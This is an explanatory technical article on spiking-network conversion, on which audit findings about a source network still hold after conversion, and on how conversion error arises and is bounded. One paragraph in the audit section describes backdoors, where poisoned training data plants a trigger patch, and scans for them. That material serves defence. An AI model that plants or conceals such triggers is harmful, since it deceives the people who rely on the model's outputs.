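# Auditing a conventional network before converting it to a spiking network

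## Conversion, audits and what it would mean to inherit a result

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives into one number and passes it on. A spiking neural network has a similar layered structure, but its units exchange all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, over a series of rounds. Spiking networks suit neuromorphic chips, whose circuits are modelled on neurons and synapses, and can run there on very little energy. However, training them takes a lot of computation, so engineers often train a conventional network (the source network) and then convert it into a spiking one (the converted network).

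Conversion has become attractive for controllers in cyber-physical systems, such as aircraft or vehicles, where software steers a physical process. *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for it. Engineers avoid training a spiking network, and they can build on conventional networks already tested or verified. The second reason holds only if findings about the source network still apply to the converted one. Whether they do depends on how the two networks compute and on what the auditor found.

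### From a conventional neuron to a spiking one

A unit in the source network multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the products. It passes on the sum, z, if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is written h(z) = max(0, z). Training sets the weights. After training, the network computes the output for a given input in a single pass through the layers.

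The usual spiking counterpart is the integrate-and-fire neuron. It holds a running sum, the membrane potential, and works through a fixed number of rounds, the timesteps, whose number is written T. Bu, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal ANN-SNN Conversion for High-Accuracy and Ultra-Low-Latency Spiking Neural Networks*, describe a timestep with equations that, for one neuron, come to this:

- m(t) = v(t−1) + weighted input at timestep t
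- s(t) = 1 if m(t) has reached the threshold θ, and 0 otherwise
- v(t) = m(t) − s(t)·θ

Here v is the membrane potential carried from one timestep to the next, m is the potential just before it is compared with the threshold θ, and s records the spike. The last line is the soft reset, which subtracts θ from the potential after a spike and keeps any remainder. Under rate coding, the neuron represents a number equal to its spike count divided by T, multiplied by θ.

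Suppose a spiking neuron has a threshold of 1, a membrane potential that starts at zero and a constant input of 0.4. A ReLU unit with the same input would output 0.4.

| Timestep | Potential after adding 0.4 | Spike | Potential carried forward | Firing rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | no | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.6 | no | 0.6 | 0.25 |
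| 5 | 1.0 | yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.8 | no | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.6 | no | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.0 | yes | 0 | 0.40 |

The neuron spikes at timesteps 3, 5, 8 and 10, so after ten timesteps its rate is 0.4, which matches the ReLU unit. After four timesteps the rate is 0.25, because the neuron has received 1.6 but sent on only 1.0, and the remaining 0.6 is still in the membrane. Dividing that 0.6 by the four timesteps gives 0.15, the gap between the two outputs. The table also shows that one more timestep does not always help, since the rate is right at timestep 5 and wrong again at timestep 6.

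Small conventions change the result even in this example. At timesteps 5 and 10 the potential exactly equals the threshold. If the neuron had to exceed the threshold before spiking, it would spike at 3, 6 and 8, and the rate after ten timesteps would be 0.3. A hard reset, which discards the remainder by setting the potential to zero after every spike, would give spikes at 3, 6 and 9, and the rate would settle near one third however long the neuron ran.

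For a constant negative input, the ReLU unit and the spiking neuron both output zero, because the neuron never reaches its threshold. For inputs above the threshold, their outputs differ because the neuron can spike at most once per timestep. Bu and colleagues call this clipping error. They distinguish it from quantization error, which comes from the limited number of possible firing rates, and unevenness error, which comes from the order in which spikes arrive.

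### How engineers convert a network, and why

*PASCAL* (Ramesh and Srinivasan, 2025) sets out the standard procedure. The engineer builds a spiking network with the same architecture as the source network, copies in the trained weights, and replaces the ReLU units with integrate-and-fire neurons. The engineer then chooses a threshold for each layer so that firing rates are proportional to the original activations, and sets the number of time steps, T. Many implementations feed the real-valued image or sensor reading directly into the first layer instead of encoding it as spikes.

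Setting the thresholds takes the most judgement. With a low threshold, many neurons spike at every timestep, so their firing rates cannot rise when their input grows. With a high one, most neurons spike so rarely that a short run cannot separate one activation from another. Bu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that nearly 99.9% of activations in a trained network lie in the lowest third of the range. A threshold at the maximum would therefore reserve most of the available firing rates for a small fraction of activations, and the earlier work proposed the 99.9th percentile instead. Other methods also use spike statistics from the converted network. Bu and colleagues have the source network learn the threshold during training, along with its weights.

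Their method replaces ReLU during training with an activation that can take only a fixed number of levels. The resulting quantized source network has its own weights, so an audit of an earlier ReLU version does not cover it, even if the two have the same architecture and similar accuracy. The auditor has to examine the network whose weights the engineer will copy.

Choosing the number of timesteps, T, involves a compromise between fidelity and speed. In a controller, the physical process limits T. Gupta and colleagues calculate the maximum by dividing the control period by the duration of one timestep and rounding down. A controller that must respond every 20 milliseconds, on a chip that needs 3 milliseconds per timestep, can run for at most six timesteps. Because the output depends on T, the same weights define different functions at T = 4 and T = 32, and a finding about one may not hold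 for the other.

The main argument for conversion is that spiking networks are hard to train directly. The developer has to run the network forward through all its timesteps and then accumulate error gradients back over them, which Ramesh and Srinivasan describe as heavy in both computation and memory. Bu and colleagues add that common training software offers only limited optimisation for such networks. Directly trained networks do tend to need few timesteps, typically less than a few tens, whereas converted networks have often needed hundreds or thousands. That gap has narrowed, and by converting a quantized source network, Bu and colleagues reached 91.18% accuracy in two timesteps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

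### What an audit of the source network can deliver

An audit of the source network can produce several kinds of findings, which differ in how many inputs they cover and whether they concern the network's output.

The most common audit findings are test results. The auditor runs the network on a finite set of examples and reports its accuracy or average error on them. This figure supports a statistical estimate for new inputs from the same source, but it doesn't rule out any output for a particular new input.

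A proved output range is a claim, established with a verification tool, that the output lies within a given interval for every input in a stated region, including the infinitely many that nobody tested. For a controller, this interval is the safe range within which each command to the physical system must stay. The claim would be false if even one input in the region produced an output outside the interval.

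For a classifier, the auditor may look for a robustness margin. The network picks the class with the highest score, and the gap between the top two scores measures how far it is from changing its answer. A robustness proof shows that this gap stays positive for every input within some distance of a given example, so no small disturbance of the image can change the decision. These proofs are usually local, covering only inputs near the examples the auditor chose.

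A backdoor scan checks for sabotage. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may teach a network to give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and to behave normally otherwise. Scanning tools search for such triggers or for suspicious patterns of activity inside the network. A clean scan means that the search found nothing, which is weaker evidence than a proof that no trigger exists.

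Finally, the auditor may have an explanation of internal units, for instance that a certain unit responds to wheels and contributes to the class "truck". This explanation is about the numbers inside the network, which could differ between two networks even if they gave identical answers to every input.

### Three ways to inherit a result

Let f be the function the source network computes, and g the function the converted network computes for a fixed T. A finding about f could extend to g if the two functions are equal, if the difference between them is bounded, or if the finding is proved separately for g.

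Equality means f(x) = g(x) for every input x in the region the audit covers. Ramesh and Srinivasan use a strict version for classifiers, in which two models are mathematically equivalent if they assign the same probability to every class for all inputs. Any finding that concerns outputs alone then carries over, including test results, proved output ranges and robustness margins. An explanation of internal units does not carry over unless the networks also correspond layer by layer. A clean backdoor scan carries over if it relied on a search through outputs, because the same search on the converted network would end the same way, but equal outputs are not enough if the scan relied on internal activity.

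When the networks differ, a bound on the difference may be enough to carry a result over. Suppose a controller's safe range runs from −1 to 1 and the auditor has proved that the source network's output stays between −0.9 and 0.85. The smaller of the two margins is 0.1. If the conversion error is at most 0.08 for every input in the region, the converted network's output stays between −0.98 and 0.93, and the property holds. If the best available bound is 0.12, the output could be as low as −1.02 under that bound. The property is then unproven, but it may still hold because the converted network may never produce such an output.

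For a classifier, the conversion error in each score must be less than half the gap between the top score and the runner-up, because conversion can lower the first and raise the second at the same time. If the gap is 0.6, an error of up to 0.25 in each score leaves a gap of at least 0.1, but an error of 0.35 could reverse the order.

The words "for every input" matter because developers normally report a conversion's average error over a test set, which does not bound the error at any particular input. Gupta and colleagues describe a double-pendulum controller that met its target for mean squared error but still violated its safe range. Their setup also leaves little margin, because they take the safe range from the computed output range of the source network itself. The source network's output may therefore reach the limit, and then even a small conversion error in the wrong direction breaks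 the property.

The remaining option is to prove the property afresh on the converted network. The auditor takes only the statement of the property from the source network, so the proof doesn't depend on how closely the two networks agree. The calculation is harder, because a verification tool has to track the potential and spikes of every neuron at every timestep. The problem therefore grows with T, and the result applies only to the T that the auditor chose.

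Gupta and colleagues name two formal ways to guarantee safety. One can prove that the networks are equivalent "modulo the safety requirements", or verify the spiking network against those requirements. This kind of equivalence allows the outputs to differ as long as the difference cannot affect safety, so a difference with a small enough bound is acceptable. In 2024 they knew of only a handful of studies on equivalence between conventional and spiking networks, none of them about controllers, and of no earlier work on the safety of converted controllers.

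### What aviation guidance asks of a transformed model

Aviation regulators have dealt with the general form of this problem, since a trained model nearly always changes before it runs on its final hardware. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses these changes in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It asks developers to state in advance how far the deployed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's, and to validate how every transformation after training affects behaviour and performance. They must also verify that no transformation has adversely altered the properties they meant to preserve. EASA expects this step to need specific verification methods, such as formal methods, but also mentions rerunning the same test data to confirm that the results are the same. Developers must then evaluate performance, stability and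 robustness again on the deployed model. If an optimisation does change behaviour, it has to be verified within the learning process, and a conversion to spikes with noticeable error would seem to fall under this rule. The text is anticipatory guidance and is not yet binding. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June, which extends the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and a paper by EASA (2026) for a September conference still listed it as a proposal. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. Industry is drafting its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples and will exclude the most safety-critical functions. EUROCAE,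 one of the two bodies behind the standard, lists December 31, 2026 as the target date for publication.

According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the draft standard's main aim for implementation is semantics preservation, which means that the model on the final hardware should keep the meaning of the trained model. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer could show this. The developer can repeat all the verification on the deployed model or reproduce the training software's arithmetic exactly, but exact reproduction takes a great deal of effort and ties the result to one version of that software. Valot and colleagues propose a less extreme option, an error budget. If the requirement allows an error of 1.0 against the true values, and the trained model's worst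 error on the test data is 0.8, the deployed model can differ from the trained one by up to 0.2 on any test example and still comply.

These options correspond closely to a fresh proof, equality and a bounded difference, but the error budget covers less than a safety proof would need. Valot and colleagues measure the difference between the models over a finite dataset, which is enough to carry over a test result on that same dataset. A proved output range applies to every input in a region, so preserving it would require a bound on the difference across the whole region.

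Their industrial cases also change the network less than conversion to spikes does. They consider conventional networks at reduced numerical precision or on embedded hardware, and they grade how faithfully a deployed model reproduces the trained one on four levels. The lowest level fixes only the mathematical formula. The second adds the number format, the third adds the order of the individual operations, and the highest adds the assignment of those operations to parts of the processor, so that the outputs agree to the last bit. Reduced precision affects only the levels above the formula, but conversion to spikes changes the formula itself, because a ReLU unit can output any non-negative number, whereas an integrate-and-fire neuron that runs for T timesteps can represent only T + 1 values. An ordinary ReLU network therefore can't be matched exactly. An exact match is possible only if the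 source network already computes with a matching set of values.

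## Where the converted network's output departs from the original's

Adding up everything that enters and leaves a spiking neuron's membrane gives an exact formula for the gap between its output and that of the ReLU unit it replaces. The neuron's update rules combine into one equation for each timestep:

v(t) − v(t−1) = W·x(t) − s(t)·θ

Here W holds the weights and x(t) holds the values arriving from the previous layer at timestep t. Bu and colleagues add up these equations from timestep 1 to timestep T. The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving v(T) − v(0) on the left. Dividing by T and rearranging gives the layer identity:

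average output = weighted average input − (v(T) − v(0)) / T

The average output is the number the neuron represents under rate coding. The weighted average input, z, is the sum the ReLU unit would compute if the previous layer's rates matched the source network's activations. The last term is the change in membrane potential over the run, divided by the number of timesteps, T. Any input not emitted as spikes remains in the membrane at the end as residual potential. The identity is exact for any T and any order of spikes, but it requires the soft reset.

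If z is positive, the ReLU unit outputs it unchanged, so the last term is the whole difference between the two outputs. In the earlier example with a constant input of 0.4, this difference was 0.15 after four timesteps. If z is negative, the ReLU unit outputs zero, so the error is the spiking neuron's entire output.

### Three kinds of error

The three kinds of conversion error correspond to different values of the final potential.

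Clipping error arises when a neuron's input z is above its threshold. With a threshold of 1 and an input of 1.3, the neuron spikes at every timestep and its potential still grows by 0.3 each time. After T timesteps the potential is 0.3T, so the neuron's average output stays 0.3 below its input however long the network runs. To remove the error, the engineer has to raise the threshold or train the source network with activations capped at the threshold.

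If the potential starts at zero and ends between zero and θ, the only remaining error is quantization error. The output is z rounded down to a multiple of θ/T, so it falls short by less than θ/T. Many methods start the potential at θ/2 instead, which rounds z to the nearest multiple and limits the error to θ/(2T) in either direction. Quantization error shrinks as T grows.

Unevenness error occurs when the potential ends outside that range. A negative final potential means the neuron sent too many spikes, and a potential of θ or more means it sent too few. *Ultra-Low-Latency Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on object detection, calls the second case an overflow. *FAS* (2025) reports the same three errors in spiking language models and calls unevenness error "temporal error".

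Much of the conversion literature sets unevenness aside and estimates the neuron's output with a formula:

average output ≈ θ · clip(⌊(zT + v(0)) / θ⌋ / T, 0, 1)

The half-brackets round down to a whole number of spikes, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Bu and colleagues state in their appendix that the formula assumes that if the average input lies between zero and the threshold, the input at every timestep does too, and similarly for averages below zero or above the threshold. A first-layer neuron with constant input meets this condition, but a deeper neuron, which receives spikes through both positive and negative weights, often does not.

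### The same spikes in a different order

In an example from Bu and colleagues, one neuron receives input from two others through weights of 2 and −2. The source activations in the original network are 0.6 and 0.4, so the ReLU unit outputs 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. The converted network runs for five time steps with all thresholds set to 1, and the two input neurons spike three times and twice, which represents 0.6 and 0.4 exactly. The receiving neuron's output still depends on when those five spikes arrive.

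| | Alternating | Positive input first | Negative input first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted input, timesteps 1 to 5 | 2, −2, 2, −2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, −2, −2 | −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Potential before the threshold check | 2, −1, 1, −2, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 1, −2 | −2, −4, −2, 0, 2 |
| Potential carried forward | 1, −1, 0, −2, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 0, −2 | −2, −4, −2, 0, 1 |
| Timesteps with a spike | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
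| Average output | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer identity | 0.4 − 0/5 = 0.4 | 0.4 + 2/5 = 0.8 | 0.4 − 1/5 = 0.2 |

When the positive input comes first, the neuron spikes four times before the negative input arrives, which the negative input can't undo. When the negative input comes first, the neuron spends most of the run recovering and spikes only once. No order of these two inputs can produce fewer than one spike or more than four. The estimation formula gives 0.4 in all three cases.

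Bu and colleagues prove that a neuron never sends too few spikes if its threshold equals the largest input that any pattern of incoming spikes could produce in one timestep, because its potential after a spike check then always stays below the threshold. The neuron can still send too many spikes. In the example, that threshold is 2, and with the positive input first, the neuron spikes at timesteps 1, 2 and 3 and its potential ends at −4. Its output is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, three times the correct value. High thresholds also require more timesteps to reach a given accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network with thresholds at the maximum activation scored 1.00% at four timesteps, no better than guessing, and 51.70% at 256. With thresholds learned in training, it scored 69.62% at four.

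Uneven spike arrival can also make a neuron fire when it should stay silent. Swapping the two input rates in the example makes z −0.4, so the ReLU unit outputs zero. But if the positive spikes arrive first, the spiking neuron fires twice before the negative ones arrive, and outputs 0.4. *MSAT* (2023) treats these spikes of inactivated neurons as a separate part of the conversion error. They matter if the audit relied on certain units being off for a whole region of inputs, as many verification methods do.

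### What happens when someone shuffles the spikes

In *Temporal Misalignment in ANN-SNN Conversion and Its Mitigation via Probabilistic Spiking Neurons*, Bojković and colleagues (2025) measured how much the order of spikes matters in full-sized networks. They took converted image classifiers and randomly rearranged each neuron's spikes in time before passing them to the next layer. They kept each neuron's spike count, the weights and the thresholds the same.

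Accuracy rose, often by a lot. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 network (a standard image classifier with 16 weight layers) rose from 24.22% to 70.54% at eight timesteps, compared with 77.87% for its source network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a VGG-16 network converted by Bu and colleagues' method went from 50.97% to 73.65% at 16 timesteps, close to its source network's accuracy. BojWu and colleagues also tried every order of four timesteps on a CIFAR-100 network, and the rearranged orders gave higher accuracy than the original.

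Shuffling a layer's output doesn't change the weighted average input to the next layer, so by the layer identity it can affect the next layer's output only through the final potential. The gains from shuffling therefore come from reducing unevenness error, which must have been large in the original networks.

Bojković and colleagues explain the effect with a neuron that represents 0.25 by spiking only in the first of four timesteps. In that timestep, the neuron it feeds receives the full weight, as though the activation were 1. After a random shuffle, the first timestep has a three-quarters chance of being empty, and zero is closer to 0.25 than 1 is. They prove that the input, averaged over all shuffles, is the same at every timestep. Without shuffling, a layer's early spikes depend only on the previous layer's early spikes, which are the least accurate, and the error builds up with depth.

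Shuffled networks did worse in some comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the shuffled VGG-16 network scored 94.10% at 64 timesteps, while an existing method scored 95.40%. But the shuffled network also scored lower (38.01% against 60.72%) at one timestep, where there is nothing to shuffle. The networks must therefore differ in something else, probably the calibration step that the existing method includes.

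Random shuffling makes the converted network harder to audit because the same image can produce different outputs on different runs. A proof would have to cover every order that the shuffle could produce. Even without shuffling, the output depends on the order of spikes across timesteps, so hardware that delays some spikes by a timestep can change the output.

### How error passes through the layers

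So far we have assumed that each layer receives the right average inputs. In a deep network, this holds only for the first layer, which receives the same image or sensor reading in both networks. *Spiking Neural Networks with Consistent Mapping Relations Allow High-Accuracy Inference* (2024) describes how error begins in the first layer and leaves every later layer with inputs that differ from those in the original network.

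Deng and Gu (2021), in *Optimal Conversion of Conventional Artificial Neural Networks to Spiking Neural Networks*, divide a layer's total error into two parts. One is the error that the layer's own spiking neurons add. The other is the error that arrives from the previous layer, after passing through the weights and the activation function. A ReLU unit never enlarges a difference between two inputs, which gives a simple inequality:

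error after layer l ≤ (size of the weights in layer l) × (error after layer l−1) + (error added in layer l)

The size of a layer's weights is the largest factor by which they can multiply a difference between two inputs. *Inference-Scale Complexity in ANN-SNN Conversion for High-Performance and Low-Power Applications* (2024) applies this limit layer by layer, starting from zero error at the input, to bound the error of the final output. Two converted networks with equally accurate neurons can have very different error bounds because their weights differ. Suppose that each layer adds an error of at most 0.05 and its weights can double a difference. The bound is then 0.05 after one layer, 0.15 after two, 0.35 after three and more than 51 after ten. If the weights halve every difference instead, the error stays below 0.1 however many layers there are.

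The inequality must change if the audited source network is quantized, because its activation rises in steps. If the levels are 0.25 apart and the activation rounds down, a weighted input of 0.51 gives an output of 0.5, while 0.49 gives 0.25, so an incoming error of 0.02 becomes an error of 0.25. The bound for each layer must therefore allow for an extra level, even if the spiking neurons reproduce the steps perfectly.

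### Which results can support a proof

A proof about the converted network needs a worst-case error bound, meaning one that holds for every input in the region. Two 2021 papers that are often cited for their error formulas don't provide such a bound for a whole network.

*Optimal ANN-SNN Conversion for Fast and Accurate Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compares a layer's firing rates after t timesteps with the rates that the source network predicts. Its error measure, K, is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of rates, divided by the sum of the squared predicted rates. The paper proves that K < 2Ω/t, where Ω is the sum of the predicted rates divided by the sum of their squares. If the predicted rate for every neuron in a layer is one spike every two timesteps, Ω is 2. After 32 timesteps, K is then below 0.125, which allows a relative difference (the square root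 of K) of up to 35%.

The proof assumes each neuron's spike count is the predicted number rounded down. This is correct for a first-layer neuron with constant input, but it leaves out unevenness error and error from earlier layers. Ding and colleagues also scale the network by the largest activation in a finite dataset, so a new input could produce a larger activation and cause clipping.

A separate proof that the two networks agree in the limit as the number of timesteps T grows assumes that every potential stays between zero and the threshold. That assumption fails in the worked example, but the conclusion still holds for constant input if the source network caps its activations at the thresholds. The potential only has to stay within some fixed range, because the potential divided by T then goes to zero as T grows.

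Suppose that a neuron's running total of input never strays by more than B from the straight line it would follow if the correct average arrived at every timestep. Suppose also that this average is between zero and the threshold θ, and that the potential starts at zero. Just after a spike, the potential is at least zero, and uneven arrival can then lower it by at most 2B. When the neuron does not spike, its potential is below θ, and uneven arrival can then raise it by at most 2B. The potential therefore stays between −2B and θ + 2B, and the running total of output strays by at most θ + 3B. The same limit holds for averages outside that range. Multiplying this limit by the sum of the next neuron's absolute weights gives B for the next layer.

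First-layer neurons have B = 0, so the error in every layer shrinks in proportion to 1/T. But the guarantee is weak at practical values of T. If thresholds are 1 and each neuron's absolute weights add up to 2, the totals can be off by as much as 1, 7 and 43 in the first three layers. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 after the third layer would take 430 timesteps.

Neurons that wait for all their input before they spike allow a much tighter bound on the error, because the order in which the input arrives no longer matters. BojWu and colleagues designed such a neuron to imitate the effect of shuffling. It spikes at random, but its output is always one of the two levels nearest the correct value, provided the activation does not exceed the threshold. They prove that the weighted input to the next layer is then off by at most θ/T times the largest sum of absolute weights. In the three-layer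 example the final error is at most 7/T, so 70 timesteps would be enough to keep it within 0.1. These neurons add delay, since each layer has to wait for the previous one to finish.

Deng and Gu estimate that, on average, the smallest achievable increase in the network's loss (the score that training minimises) is about NV²/(4T), for N layers with threshold V. Their derivation approximates the loss near the source network's outputs, treats its curvature as constant, and assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each interval between two levels. The formula is useful to designers because it implies that doubling T should roughly halve the loss from conversion, but it does not bound the largest error on any one input. Bu and colleagues' theorem that the expected error of a suitably trained network is zero does not bound it either, and also assumes evenly spread inputs. BojWu and colleagues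 point out that this assumption generally fails in practice.

Measured accuracy is even weaker evidence, because it does not show whether the two networks agree. Bu and colleagues' VGG-16 network scored 95.52% on CIFAR-10 before conversion and 95.54% after, at 32 timesteps. Of the 10,000 test images, the original network got 448 wrong and the converted one 446, so they could disagree on as few as two images or as many as 894.

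### Correcting the residual potential

Because residual potential accounts for the error of an active neuron, several recent methods are designed to control it. *Efficient ANN-SNN Conversion with Error Compensation Learning* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lets a neuron send a negative spike when its potential falls below a small negative value, but only if it has already sent a positive spike. The negative spike cancels an earlier spike and adds the threshold back to the potential. The converted network reached 94.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in two timesteps.

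In the worked example, the negative-spike rule would reduce the output from 0.8 to 0.6 when the positive input comes first. The neuron sends one negative spike at timestep 5, but the run ends before it can send the second one it needs. When the negative input comes first, the rule changes nothing because the neuron has sent too few spikes. Negative spikes therefore reduce unevenness error but don't usefully limit it in a short run.

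Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the staircase problem in *Reducing ANN-SNN Conversion Error via Residual Membrane Potential Alignment*. A neuron whose residual potential lies close to the boundary between two levels will send one spike too many or too few after even a small input error, while a neuron in the middle of an interval can tolerate the same error. Chen and colleagues therefore freeze the weights and thresholds and train the initial potential further, so that the typical input for each class of image falls near the middle of an interval. They also add a layer in which neighbouring neurons suppress one another, which makes the inputs less variable.

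With both changes, the accuracy of a VGG-16 network on ImageNet rose from 50.92% to 56.46% at 16 timesteps, still well below the source network's 71.39%. At two timesteps, it fell from 1.48% to 1.15%. Adjusting the initial potential alone raised the accuracy of a vision transformer by 7.19 percentage points at two timesteps and 1.75 at four. The method makes boundary cases rarer, but its theory assumes inputs that roughly follow a bell curve, so an unusual input can still land on a boundary. The method also shifts the source network's activation levels and sometimes adds layers, so the audit has to come after this training.

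For controllers, *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control* (2026) carries part of the residual potential over from one decision to the next.

### Additional error in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models, contain operations that the layer identity does not cover. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of training methods for spiking networks, lists three that have no natural spiking equivalent: softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one; layer normalization, which rescales a list of activations to a standard spread; and attention, which multiplies activations by one another.

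The identity holds because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. This is not true of the exponentials in softmax. If a value is 0 at one timestep and 2 at the next, its average is 1. The exponential of that average is about 2.72, but the average of the two exponentials is about 4.19. Products have the same problem. Two neurons that each spike once in two timesteps, but never together, have rates of 0.5 and should give a product of 0.25, but multiplying their spikes at each timestep gives zero. *One-Timestep is Enough* (2025) lists this non-linearity error as a fourth kind. A network that runs for a single timestep does no averaging over time, so it avoids non-linearity and unevenness error but still has clipping and quantization error.

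Other methods break the operations into simpler functions and build special neurons to approximate each one. *LAS* (2025) does this for the exponential and the reciprocal in softmax. *Training-Free ANN-to-SNN Conversion for High-Performance Spiking Transformer* (2025) divides layer normalization into squaring, a reciprocal square root and multiplication. A worst-case bound for such a network must include the error of every approximation over the full range of values it might receive. It must also account for normalization dividing by the spread of the activations. A spread of 0.1 can make an incoming error about ten times larger. The spread changes from input to input, so the auditor cannot calculate this factor from the weights alone.

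## The number of timesteps and the precision of the numbers

A spiking neuron's firing rate over T timesteps moves in steps of 1/T, so more timesteps let it represent finer differences. But every timestep takes time and energy. Bu and colleagues estimated that a converted VGG-16 network needs 0.014 millijoules to classify one CIFAR-100 image in four timesteps, 0.111 in 32 and 0.222 in 64. Going from 32 to 64 timesteps raised accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points.

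By the same estimate, the source network needs 7.85 millijoules. That comparison leaves out memory access and assumes that a conventional operation uses about 160 times as much energy as a spiking one. Ramesh and Srinivasan assume a ratio of about five. At 64 timesteps the converted network performs 4.6 times as many operations as the source network, so with their ratio it would save little or no energy. Yang, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *SpikeTAD* that the computation multiplies in video, because the network runs all its timesteps for every frame. Developers therefore look for the fewest timesteps that give acceptable accuracy.

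### A source network with a fixed number of levels

To make small values of T usable, Bu and colleagues replace ReLU in the source network with an activation that rises in equal steps:

a = λ · clip(⌊zL/λ + φ⌋ / L, 0, 1), with φ = 1/2

Here z is the weighted input, L is the number of activation levels, and λ is the largest output, which each layer learns during training. The function rounds z to the nearest multiple of λ/L, the size of one level, and keeps the result between 0 and λ. Without the half-step shift, φ, it would round down instead. After training, the engineer copies the weights, sets each threshold θ equal to λ and starts each membrane potential at θ/2.

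A staircase function has no useful slope for training, so Bu and colleagues treat its slope as 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. They also replace max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest activation in a group, with layers that pass on the average. An audit has to cover the network with both changes.

The table compares one unit of this kind with a spiking neuron that receives the same input at every timestep. There are 4 levels, and λ and θ are both 1.

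| Weighted input z | ReLU | Quantized source network, L = 4 | Spiking neuron, T = 2 | Spiking neuron, T = 4 | Spiking neuron, T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
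| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What the two theorems cover

Bu and colleagues prove two theorems about this method. The theorems cover a single layer that receives the same input in both networks, and they use the estimated error, which leaves out unevenness error.

By Theorem 1, the estimated error for the activation without the shift (φ = 0) is zero if T = L, θ = λ and the membrane potential starts at zero. The proof substitutes these values into the formula for the spiking neuron's output, which then becomes the formula for the activation. The same substitution works with the half-step shift if the potential starts at θ/2, which is why the columns for L = 4 and T = 4 agree.

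Theorem 2 applies to the shifted activation. If θ = λ and the potential starts at φθ, the expected estimated error is zero for any T and L when φ = 1/2. This expectation is over z, assumed to be evenly spread within each small interval between neighbouring levels. The proof also needs inputs to be as common just above zero as just below the threshold. Otherwise, there is a remainder proportional to the difference between the two densities and to 1/T². Yang and colleagues restate the result with the same condition. This condition is demanding because activations in trained networks tend to cluster near zero.

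Even if all the assumptions hold, an average error of zero doesn't limit the error on any single input. With L = 4 and T = 8, the spiking neuron's output is 0.125 higher than the source unit's for a quarter of inputs between 0 and 1 and 0.125 lower for another quarter, so the errors cancel in the average. If T is reduced to 2, the output is off by 0.25 for half of the inputs. For other values of L and T, the difference is at most θ/(2T) + θ/(2L), as long as there is no unevenness error.

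Errors in different neurons may not cancel either. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives input from 100 such neurons at T = 8, through weights of size 0.1. If their errors are independent, the combined error is typically about 0.09. But if an input makes all the weighted errors have the same sign, they can add up to 1.25, which is more than the threshold. A safety proof has to allow for such an input or show that it can't occur.

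### Accuracy when T equals L, and beyond

Bu and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100 with different numbers of levels, then ran each converted network for different numbers of timesteps. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Levels in source network | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 8 | T = 16 | T = 32 | T = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2 | 64.96 | 68.00 | 70.72 | 71.87 | 72.28 | 72.35 |
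| L = 4 | 63.79 | 69.62 | 73.96 | 76.24 | 77.01 | 77.10 |
| L = 8 | 52.46 | 62.09 | 70.71 | 74.83 | 76.41 | 76.73 |
| L = 16 | 41.71 | 53.38 | 65.76 | 72.80 | 75.60 | 76.37 |
| L = 32 | 21.41 | 32.21 | 50.46 | 67.32 | 74.60 | 76.18 |

A source network with few levels does better in a short run, but with only two levels the accuracy stops rising at about 72%. With one level, Bu and colleagues could not train the source network. They recommend four or eight levels.

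The estimated error is zero wherever T = L, yet in every row the accuracy keeps rising after that point. Bu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap at T = L to unevenness error. *CSDformer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this error can be in image transformers converted with T = L = 4. With ordinary integrate-and-fire neurons, the converted networks scored 67.76% on CIFAR-100 and 2.21% on ImageNet. When every neuron collected input for three timesteps before it could spike, the same weights gave 79.79% and 76.36%. Only the timing of the spikes changed, so unevenness error accounts for the difference. Several conversions designed to be exact rely on a similar delay before spiking.

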